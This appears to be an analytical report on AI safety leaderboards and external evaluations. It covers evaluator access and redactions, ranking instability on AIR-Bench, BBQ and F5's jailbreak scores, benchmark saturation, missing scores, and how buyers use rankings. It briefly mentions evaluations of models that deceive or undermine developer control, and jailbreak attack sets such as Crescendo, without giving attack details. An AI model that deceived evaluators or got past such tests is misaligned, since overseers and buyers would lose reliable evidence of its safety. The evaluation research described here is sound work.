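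METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was an early test of these terms. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see how much is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

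OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control and will publish two reports.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
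- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of its findings.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research and Transluce to redact confidential information, and both can say publicly how the redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says that Transluce also can't publish results for internal-only models. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

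Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to give evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of that promise. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

These assessments won't fill the gaps in a public leaderboard, even if they go well. A leaderboard needs results from the same tests on every developer's models, and each assessor is answering a different question about one company. Transluce may run some of its own tests on OpenAI's released models and publish the results, but it would still need to run them on Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce a ranking. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter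 as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

An earlier METR project came closer to a comparison. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time. The four rivals were evidently willing to do this during the same month. But METR was assessing the risk from AI agents used inside these companies, and ranking models for customers would require different tests.

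### How far to trust these accounts

Most of the people who describe these obstacles stand to benefit if developers or funders respond with more time, access and money. But evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill, so they may keep quiet about the worst problems. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to both short testing windows and limited access. He was probably freer to say so than current METR staff.

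Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to oversee Anthropic. As evidence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but they could still influence how it judges Anthropic. They matter less for a simple factual claim, such as that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, because Anthropic could easily dispute it if it were false.

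The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify what developers tell it. Developers want to seem open to outside testing, so their admissions are more believable than their assurances. For example, OpenAI's statement that it caps testers' quotas is stronger evidence than its statement that payment never depends on the results.

The obstacles with the best support are those that both sides describe:

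| Obstacle | Evaluators, operators or press | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| No public interface | The Decoder, WaveSpeed | Meta, in de Paola and colleagues |
| Capped quotas | Axios | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in the Future of Life Institute's index |
| Confidentiality terms | Transluce, METR | OpenAI, in the same index |
| Release to selected users | llmx-tech, Future of Life Institute | – |
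| Shorter testing windows | Axios | Unclear from survey answers |
| Price | Axios, FAR.AI, Kapoor and colleagues | – |
| Staff time | Hugging Face's leaderboard team, HELM's maintainers | – |
| Account bans | – | – |

Even good evidence that an obstacle exists doesn't show that it kept a particular model off a leaderboard. Only MLCommons named missing systems and tied their absence to the providers' terms or requests. The timing of Muse Spark's interface strongly suggests that access was the obstacle, but no operator has confirmed this.

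## Repeated tests and what they show about ageing rankings

An old safety ranking would do little harm if developers' new models ranked about where their old ones did. Two organisations have published enough repeated results to check this. The Future of Life Institute looks up results from the same safety tests for each edition of its AI Safety Index, and F5 publishes new scores every month. In both cases the order changed considerably, though not always because the models had changed.

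### Two rounds of AIR-Bench

AIR-Bench scores are the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The Future of Life Institute retrieved scores on 3 November 2025 for its Winter 2025 edition and on 31 May 2026, 209 days later, for its Summer 2026 edition. Seven companies had a score both times. The last column ranks these seven, with an equals sign for a tie.

| Company | Winter 2025 model | Score | Summer 2026 model | Score | Change in rank |
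|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0.93 | GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 1 to 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.86 | 2 to 3= |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | Qwen3.6 Max (preview) | 0.86 | 3 to 3= |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 4 to 6= |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | GLM 5.1 | 0.94 | 5 to 1 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0.48 | V4 Pro | 0.78 | 6 to 5 |
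| xAI | Grok 4 | 0.40 | Grok 4.3 | 0.77 | 7 to 6= |

Z.ai ranked sixth of eight in Winter and first of eight in Summer. The Winter eight included Meta, which had no Summer score, and the Summer eight included Mistral instead. xAI's score nearly doubled, but the company stayed near the bottom because most of the others also improved.

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For these seven companies it is 0.51, which is a weak result because a sample this small needs a correlation of about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Of the 21 pairs of companies, 14 kept their order, two became ties and five reversed.

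Four of the five reversals involve Z.ai, whose two models are hard to compare. GLM-4.5-Air was a smaller stand-in for the flagship, while GLM 5.1 was a flagship, so some of Z.ai's rise from 0.55 to 0.94 may be due to the difference in size. Without Z.ai, the correlation rises to 0.88. Anthropic's entries also differ in size, since Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, but its score changed much less.

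The test conditions may have changed too. The Winter scores came from a Stanford release dated 2 October 2025. The Summer table gives a retrieval date but not a release number or who ran the tests. A different judge model or software version could have raised or lowered every score. Rerunning a few Winter models alongside the new ones would have been the simplest check, but the Summer table includes none of them. Mistral Large 3 scored only 0.40 in Summer, so the test had not become easy for every model.

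Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall average in the Summer edition is 0.77, but its scores in the four risk categories are 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.85. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, however they are weighted, so at least one of these figures is wrong or comes from a different set of answers. If the true average lies between 0.81 and 0.85, Google DeepMind ranks fifth of the seven, and the correlation between the two editions rises from 0.51 to 0.63.

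Scores changed most for the companies that had done worst. The top four in Winter moved by 0.07 at most, while the bottom three gained between 0.30 and 0.39. This makes sense because a model that already refuses 93% of harmful requests has little room to improve. Anyone still using the Winter table in June 2026 would have been about right on OpenAI and Anthropic, but far too harsh on Z.ai, DeepSeek and xAI.

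### The zero on BBQ

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero on BBQ in HELM Safety's Summer results, but its published average leaves out that score. The Future of Life Institute doesn't explain the zero or the omission.

The way Stanford runs the test is a possible cause. According to AIMS's *BBQ*, HELM presents it as forced multiple choice and marks an answer right only if it exactly matches the key. A model that wrote sentences instead of the expected letters could score zero even if every answer was correct. Whether this happened to Gemini is unknown.

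Gemini was also not the only model with a surprising score. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter table, all six models scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on BBQ. In Summer, Grok 4.3 scored 0.63, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.49 and Mistral Large 3 just 0.14. BBQ questions have three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.33. It is possible that three newer models are much more prejudiced than the older ones, but a formatting problem seems more likely, especially for Mistral. Yet only Gemini's result was left out of its average. Treating every company the same way changes the ranking:

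| Company | BBQ | Published average | Average without BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Z.ai | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Without BBQ, Z.ai falls from sixth place to last and DeepSeek rises from seventh to fifth. Removing BBQ also reverses DeepSeek's apparent decline in safety. Its published average fell from 0.87 in Winter to 0.80 in Summer, but its average on the other four tests rose from 0.84 to 0.89.

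Z.ai's last place is odd because the company came first on AIR-Bench. GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so it may refuse too much. Excessive refusal would raise a model's AIR-Bench score, because all the prompts in that test are harmful. But GLM 5.1 also had the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, where the prompts are plainly unsafe, which excessive refusal can't explain.

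### F5's monthly scores

F5's ranking allows a closer comparison because many of the same models appear month after month. It began as a product of CalypsoAI, a security company that F5 has since bought. Its main score, CASI, measures how well a model resists common jailbreaks and hidden instructions on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

The attacks change as well as the models. CalypsoAI's *Model Security Leaderboards* (2025) describes how, in August 2025, a team of AI agents reviewed more than 3,000 publications on weaknesses in language models and wrote a new set of 10,000 attack prompts. The average score across all tested models fell by 12.5%. Models would have appeared less safe in August than in July, but much of the difference came from harder tests.

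CalypsoAI itself found it hard to separate the effect of better attacks from that of weaker model security. Its average scores fell by about 4% and then 6% in spring 2025. It acknowledged that better attacks might partly explain the first drop, but after the second it blamed developers for favouring performance over security. It had also added many new models between those editions, so the averages didn't cover the same models.

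The cleanest comparison uses models with the same name in every edition. Four models appeared in F5's top ten in each month from May to August 2026, according to F5:

| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.3 | 93.6 | 92.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 77.6 | 81.1 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.5 | 74.7 | 76.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.1 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 92.4 |
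| **Average** | **92.3** | **82.2** | **83.1** | **93.7** |

All four fell in June and had recovered by August. F5 attributed the June results to changes in the models, writing that Anthropic's had "softened slightly" and that Alibaba's Qwen family had declined steeply. But three developers are unlikely to have weakened their models in the same month and repaired them by August. Alibaba has also published the weights of its Qwen3.5 models, and published weights don't change. F5 most likely changed its attacks or its scoring, though it could also have tested Qwen through a hosting service that changed its filters.

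The June drop also changed the order. The seven models that were in the top ten in both May and June all lost between 4 and 18 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini rose from last of the seven to third. The rank correlation between the two months is 0.54, about the same as for AIR-Bench over seven months with entirely new models. In May the seven scores were all between 87 and 98, so fairly small changes were enough to reorder them. Even so, a buyer who chose GPT-5.4 Nano over Mini in May would have found the order reversed 27 days later.

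Sometimes a single model's score changes sharply between tests. CalypsoAI gave Grok 4 a score of 3.32 in August 2025, the lowest it had recorded, and F5 listed the model at 76.06 in October. When a later Grok model also improved sharply, F5 noted that xAI might simply have rewritten its system prompt and could change it again. A result for a closed model can therefore go out of date without a new release.

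A new edition can also contain old results. In F5's second table, which covers attacks by autonomous agents, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored exactly 87.34 in nine consecutive editions, from October 2025 to June 2026. Its CASI score changed from month to month during the same period, so F5 probably carried the agent result forward without a new test. The archive also has at least one apparent mistake. All ten CASI scores dated February 2026 are identical to those dated April, though the March scores differ.

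F5 has a commercial interest in these results, as CalypsoAI did before it. CalypsoAI called its leaderboards "the only tools that help you find the safest model" and directed readers to its paid testing product to find out which attacks worked on which models. But that doesn't explain why F5 published much higher scores in August.

CalypsoAI also described why an unchanged test becomes less useful. Crescendo, an attack published in early 2024, became steadily less effective, while two unpublished attacks of CalypsoAI's own still worked well. The company suspected that developers were blocking the attacks they had read about without fixing the underlying weaknesses. If so, scores on an old public test will rise faster than safety does. CalypsoAI was praising its own attacks, but the explanation is plausible.

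### Saturated tests

HELM Safety's top three in Summer 2026 were within 0.02 of one another. Alibaba scored 0.99 on HarmBench and Anthropic scored 0.94, a difference of 20 out of 400 prompts that accounts for half the gap between their averages. A few replies or a different judge can change rankings this close.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation across 60 text benchmarks on all subjects. To measure it, they compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the random error to expect from a limited number of questions:

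*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ *SE*

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores and *SE* is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 0 when the models are clearly separated and close to 1 when they are indistinguishable.

XSTest in the Winter 2025 Index makes a simple example. The first and fifth scores were 0.99 and 0.96, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists 450 questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 21.2, so that huge tests don't dominate their results. The standard error is then

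√[(0.99 × 0.01 + 0.96 × 0.04) ÷ 21.2] = 0.048

so *R* is 0.03 ÷ 0.048 = 0.63 and the index is 0.67, just below the 0.7 that counts as high. The same calculation for four of HELM Safety's tests gives:

| Test | Questions | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| XSTest | 450 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| BBQ | 999 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

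These figures are approximate, because they use only the models in the Index and treat the judges' marks as simple percentages. Three of the tests became more saturated. BBQ appears to have become far better at separating models, but only because of the suspiciously low scores. A broken test can look informative, so an operator that monitors saturation also needs to check what causes the spread in scores.

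Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. These counts depend heavily on using the square root of the number of questions. If XSTest's error were based on all 450 questions, its Winter index would fall from 0.67 to almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation levels, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. Their method is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

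Age had a surprisingly weak effect on saturation. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. In an analysis that took other features into account, age and the number of questions had more consistent effects, with larger tests less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks did this.

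An operator therefore can't rely on a test's age to decide when to replace it, and a new test may not last long either. Checking the spread of scores is a more direct way to decide. Saturation can also be good news, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. If every leading model refuses all the plainly unsafe requests in SimpleSafetyTests, a buyer learns that they all meet a basic standard, and their order in the ranking doesn't matter.

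### Gaps that are not random

Most models are missing from leaderboards for reasons that may also be related to safety, so the tested models may not be a fair sample of the rest. Developers can withdraw from a test they expect to do badly on, and obscure models get less attention. CalypsoAI could not properly test Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 because Google allowed only two requests a minute. Such limits are most likely with new, popular models.

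A top-ten leaderboard leaves out models that score low. CalypsoAI began showing only its ten best models in spring 2025 but kept testing others. That August, it mentioned in its notes that three new Mistral models had averaged 13.36 and that Kimi K2 had scored 32.06. Neither result appeared in the table, and an average of the ten visible scores would have made the market look much safer than it was.

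Without assumptions about the missing models, one can calculate only upper and lower limits. In Summer 2026, eight companies averaged 0.79 on AIR-Bench and Meta had no score. The average for all nine would have been 0.70 if Meta's model had scored 0, and 0.81 if it had scored 1. The average is therefore fairly well known, but Meta could rank anywhere from first to last.

Gaps in capability results follow patterns too. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 capability benchmarks but found only 42% of the possible scores. Researchers had mostly stopped running the oldest tests on new models, and the newest tests didn't exist when the early models came out. Averaging whatever scores each model has would compare old models on easy tests with new models on hard ones. The Center for AI Safety's average for Alibaba had the same flaw on a smaller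 scale, because it omitted a test that most rivals did badly on.

The usual solution is to compare models only on tests they have all taken, which is fair but can exclude many models. In Krakauer's table, only 19 of the 39 models had a complete set of scores for five of the main benchmarks.

### What removed models do to a ranking

In one kind of ranking, removing a model can change the positions of the others. Arena, for example, estimates each model's strength from its users' votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

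*P*(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* ÷ (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

where π is a model's strength. The formula can compare two models that have never met, provided they have opponents in common. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena had stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 public models in the study (84%) without announcing it. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open models.

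They then simulated how removals could distort the ranking. In one simulation, four models competed on two types of task, the first more common early on and the second more common later. When a model that was good at the second type left halfway through, the final order of all four models differed from the order when it stayed, because its old results no longer reflected what voters were asking. In another simulation, seven models played 2,000 matches. The formula recovered their true order when enough different pairs met, but misplaced four of the seven when the matches were split into poorly connected groups.

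These simulations show what can happen under conditions the researchers chose, but they don't measure how wrong Arena's actual rankings were. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models were on Arena, and they disclose that the study began because they were dissatisfied with how Arena treated one of those models. This possible bias is less of a concern for the count of removed models, because that count comes largely from Arena's own published statistics.

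Most safety leaderboards are less vulnerable because a model's refusal rate doesn't depend on its competitors. But the first simulation closely resembles a leaderboard that changes its attacks and keeps old scores. For instance, Phi-4's unchanged result in F5's agent table may come from easier attacks than those used for the models around it.

Safety boards can also remove models without saying so. In May 2026, F5 wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 98.43 in April and 98.15 in May. Those scores would have ranked it first in April and second in May, but it was missing from the top ten in both months. F5 may have dropped it because Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would be reasonable, but readers could not have known that from the table.

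### Estimating a missing score

An operator could estimate a missing score instead of leaving a gap. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes the hardest case, in which nobody has run the model on the test at all, so the estimate has to come from the model's results on other tests and other models' results on that test.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for capability tests with a method known as joint scaling, which places models and tests on one scale. Each model *m* gets one number for capability, *C*, and each benchmark *b* gets one for difficulty, *D*, and another, α, for how sharply scores rise with capability:

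score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α*_b_*(*C_m_* − *D_b_*))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit the known scores, and the formula then estimates the missing ones. If a model's other results give it a capability of 2.0, and a test it hasn't taken has a difficulty of 1.2 and a slope of 1.5, the formula gives σ(1.5 × (2.0 − 1.2)) = σ(1.2), or about 77%.

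Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It predicted scores well on most tests with plenty of data. The exceptions varied by developer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding test, and several Claude models did worse on a test involving images.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) used two numbers per model instead of one. Its table covered 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the scores filled in. When the researchers hid known scores and predicted them, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual scores. For newly released models with five known scores, half were within 4.8 points.

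That accuracy is impressive for a buyer who wants to know roughly how good a model is at mathematics, but it isn't enough to rank the leaders on HELM Safety, where the top three are within two points of one another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that the known scores come disproportionately from popular models on popular tests, and that a different test harness can change a score by more than five points.

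Researchers also can't check the estimates that matter most. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests another way of filling such tables. It measures accuracy only on already published scores, because the real gaps have no correct answers to compare with. If developers withhold bad results, a method can do well on the published scores and still overestimate the missing ones.

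### Why estimates may fail for safety

Joint scaling works because a model that does well on one capability test usually does well on the others. Safety scores don't necessarily rise with capability. CalypsoAI found that the smallest GPT-5 model was the hardest to jailbreak and the largest was the easiest, possibly because small models can't parse complicated attacks. It also found that several new models scored lower than the ones they replaced. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 51, while GPT-4o scored 67.

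F5 published an even clearer example in March 2026. GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar capability scores of 49.8 and 53, but their CASI security scores were 37.56 and 96.61. A formula based only on capability would have predicted nearly the same security score for both and been badly wrong about at least one.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. These scores should be relatively easy to estimate from a model's capability, but they add little to what a capability ranking already shows. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard uses tests that have low correlations with capability, which makes its results more informative and its missing scores harder to estimate.

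The evidence so far suggests that safety scores on one test don't reliably predict scores on another. For the eight companies with Summer 2026 results on both AIR-Bench and HELM Safety, the rank correlation is only 0.47. Z.ai came first on one and sixth on the other. The two tests measure different things, and some HELM Safety scores look faulty, so better data might show a closer relationship.

The simplest estimate of a new model's score is the score of the developer's previous model, which readers of an old ranking are using, knowingly or not. For the seven companies with two AIR-Bench results, the median error would have been 0.07, or seven points, which is not much worse than the error Zeng and Papailiopoulos report for capability tests. The errors for DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai, however, would have been 30, 37 and 39 points. The median does not reflect errors this large, so an operator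 that publishes estimates should also report its largest errors.

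## Studies and records of how rankings are used

An outdated score does harm only if somebody acts on it. The best-documented users of leaderboards are other publications, because a report that copies a score is itself a public record. There are far fewer records of how buyers use leaderboards. Researchers have interviewed some buyers about how they choose models, but claims that a ranking influences purchases are often predictions or marketing.

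### Leaderboard scores in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is the clearest case of reuse. Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms, one of the Index's six domains, are scores from outside benchmarks, and two of those come from HELM boards. The Future of Life Institute sent the evidence to its reviewers on 3 June 2026, two days after Stanford froze both boards. The grading sheet for HELM Safety gives the retrieval date but doesn't mention the freeze, so some reviewers may not have known about it.

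Reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators. If a reviewer weighs all nine equally, the two HELM boards make up two ninths of the Current Harms grade. The institute then averages the six domains, so the boards' share of the overall score is

2/9 × 1/6 = 1/27, or about 3.7%

Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3, so moving from the worst to the best possible result on both boards would add at most 0.16 to a company's score. That is less than the smallest gap between neighbours among the top five companies (0.27), but enough to reverse the order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), or of DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). If reviewers ignored every indicator except the four benchmarks, the maximum would rise to 0.36. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much weight any reviewer gave the boards.

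For xAI and Google DeepMind, at least, other indicators clearly outweighed the benchmarks. The two companies had identical averages on HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, and xAI did better on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. Yet Google DeepMind got a C for Current Harms and xAI got an F. The reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors. The institute also found no watermarking at xAI, whereas Google DeepMind has a working system.

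The benchmarks still influenced what the reviewers wrote. They thought Alibaba Cloud had done better than expected, and the institute's summary describes DeepSeek and Mistral as performing much worse than the rest. The criticism of Mistral seems fair, because it came last on all four benchmarks. The criticism of DeepSeek has less support, because its low HELM Safety average is due in large part to the suspicious BBQ scores, although it also had the second-worst average on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard.

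Meta had no score on any of the four, but this can't have changed its overall rank. Its D- in Current Harms counts as at least 0.7, so even an A+ would have added no more than (4.3 − 0.7) ÷ 6 = 0.6 to its overall score of 1.32. With the other companies' grades unchanged, Meta would still have been fourth, behind Google DeepMind at 2.01, and an F would also have left it fourth.

The institute also reused AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research, although that project had already stopped. The institute updated the list itself, adding newer research and missing companies. Adding papers takes some reading, whereas updating a benchmark requires running it on new models, which the institute left to others.

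### Press reports

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported the Summer 2026 grades in July. It summarised the grading method and said the grades relied largely on policies, research, news reporting and company disclosures. It didn't mention the benchmark scores or the evidence cut-off, so its readers couldn't tell which models the institute had looked up, or when.

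Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers choose their own safety controls. This is a reasonable objection to treating a bare model's score as a measure of a finished product, but it doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, which has little to do with how customers set up its models.

eWeek, which writes for technology buyers, was more careful. Its article of 9 August gave the cut-off of 3 June and explained that later changes hadn't affected the grades. It advised procurement teams to ask vendors for current evaluation results, independent tests where available, and their plans for monitoring and responding to incidents. By then the evidence was at least 67 days old, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all released newer flagships than the ones in the Index's benchmark tables. A reader who followed the advice would have found this out.

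Press coverage can also turn a small test into a sweeping claim. In March 2025, Fortune published *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (Lazzaro, 2025), which reported an audit by Holistic AI, a British company that tests AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet blocked all 37 jailbreak attempts and gave no unsafe answers to 200 further prompts. OpenAI's o1 also blocked all 37, but 2% of its answers to the other prompts were unsafe, so about four answers separated the "most secure" model from the runner-up. A model that failed 8% of the time would still block all 37 jailbreak attempts in about one of every twenty such tests.

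The audit also had a coverage gap because Holistic AI couldn't run the 200 prompts on Grok-3, which had no API at the time. Lazzaro disclosed this in the article, but a reader who saw only the headline would assume the comparison was wider.

She also noted that NASA, the US Navy and the Australian government had banned DeepSeek's R1 model, and attributed the bans to the risk of misuse. She didn't trace the bans to a ranking, and they came before this audit. Critics had also raised national security concerns about R1 because it came from China, and a better jailbreak score would not have settled those concerns.

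Rankings may also influence developers. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. As evidence, he said that more than half of the companies had answered it, though there was little interest at first. But xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, didn't answer this one. Answering the survey shows only that a company cares about the Index, and Tegmark gave no example of a safety practice that had changed because of it.

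### What practitioners say

Most of the evidence on how people choose models comes from interview studies. These studies have small samples and mainly cover benchmarks and leaderboards in general rather than safety leaderboards.

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States in September 2024, shortly before HELM Safety launched. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All used benchmarks to compare models, but a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. One software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark, but another interviewee said he got very nervous when people treated a benchmark result as proof that a model was ready.

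Product and policy staff wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular job, but they could rarely learn this from public benchmarks, including those for safety. One interviewee built his company's own safety tests because the company defined safety by its own policy, which no public benchmark measured.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. They worked on products such as medical transcription, legal research and customer chatbots, mostly using other companies' models. At least seven consulted benchmarks or leaderboards when first choosing a model, and one described using Hugging Face to narrow the search. None ran standard benchmark suites on a finished product. One of the seven even called such suites "bordering on useless" for his purposes, so people may use leaderboards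 for a shortlist without trusting them much.

Most participants relied on more direct methods. Twelve began with informal trials that they called "vibe checks", 17 collected feedback from users, and 15 consulted experts such as lawyers. Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard during these interviews. Some participants could have been using a ranking that was no longer updated, but Hugging Face hosts many leaderboards and the published quotations don't identify which ones they used.

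Some people hardly use rankings. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, and found that five had known little or nothing about leaderboards for language models. Seven chose models mainly on other people's recommendations, and one participant put their influence at 90%. Participants generally distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide.

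Recommendations could spread the influence of an old ranking to people who never see it. Someone who checked a leaderboard in spring might recommend the top model to a colleague in autumn without mentioning when they looked. None of these studies traced a recommendation to its source, so this is only a possibility.

Sadeghi and colleagues also write that companies often rely on ranking platforms to choose a model. They cite four works, but at least three are about how rankings are calculated or how easily they change. Researchers who study rankings have a reason to describe them as influential, and a paper about ranking methods is weak evidence of what companies do.

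### Rankings made for buyers

Three large organisations have launched safety rankings aimed directly at companies choosing models:

| Ranking | Announced | Models covered | Promised updates | Position on buyers' own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's safety leaderboard | June 2025 | A selection from its catalogue | Periodic | Recommends testing on the buyer's own data |
| Cloud Security Alliance's RiskRubric | August 2025 | More than 40 at launch | Monthly | Offers its grades as a way to avoid them |
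| Cisco's LLM Security Leaderboard | March 2026 | No total in the launch post | As new models come out | Makes users responsible for their own assessment |

Microsoft's ranking is the most directly tied to purchases, because it is part of the catalogue from which customers deploy models. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*, relaying a Financial Times report, said the leaderboard was "expected to influence" what customers bought through Microsoft, a forecast made before the safety ranking existed. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, announced a public preview on 20 June. Customers could look for the safest model at a given level of quality, or the best model above a minimum level of safety.

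The main safety score comes from HarmBench. Microsoft sends the test's harmful requests to each model without jailbreaks and with Microsoft's own content filters turned off, so a customer who keeps the filters on will get different results from those on the leaderboard. HarmBench is also one of HELM Safety's saturated tests. Liu acknowledged that most open safety benchmarks have saturation or other design problems, and presented HarmBench as a guide to general trends.

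Coverage is also limited. Microsoft prioritizes models it sells directly, and says in a separate notice that it hasn't evaluated other models in its catalogue, including Anthropic's. Some of these may still have scores, because model pages can include results supplied by the developer. But a customer who considered only models Microsoft had tested could overlook Anthropic, whose models took eight of the top ten places when Cisco launched its leaderboard, according to *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*.

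Microsoft recommends that customers who think a score looks old check the evaluation date on the model's own page. This is useful, but few people will check the date of a score that doesn't look old. The instructions could also confuse a careful reader, because one page says higher safety scores are better and another says lower attack success rates are. Both can be true if the leaderboard converts one number into the other, but a customer who mixed them up would choose the least safe model.

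The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, offers its ranking, RiskRubric, as a replacement for buyers' tests. Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, said it would spare security teams "time-consuming and costly tests". RiskRubric grades each model from A to F on six subjects, including privacy, security and harmful content, using more than 1,000 reliability prompts and 200 adversarial ones. Customers can request models it hasn't covered.

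Sima suggested downloading the report cards for audits and risk registers, the lists that companies keep of known risks and how they manage them. A downloaded card doesn't change when RiskRubric updates the grade. Even if RiskRubric keeps its promise of monthly updates, a company could cite a year-old grade for a model that has since changed. The same can happen with any ranking that people save as a document, but they can easily avoid it by recording the test date and setting a date to check again.

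In the launch post for Cisco's leaderboard, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley say companies can use it to compare models before choosing one to deploy, but a disclaimer makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether a model is adequate. Half of each score comes from single prompts and half from longer conversations in which the attacker gradually builds up to a harmful request. Cisco tests models without extra filters where it can, although some cloud providers have filters it can't turn off. The disclaimer protects Cisco legally, but it is also good advice, because most finished products have filters and instructions that Cisco didn't test.

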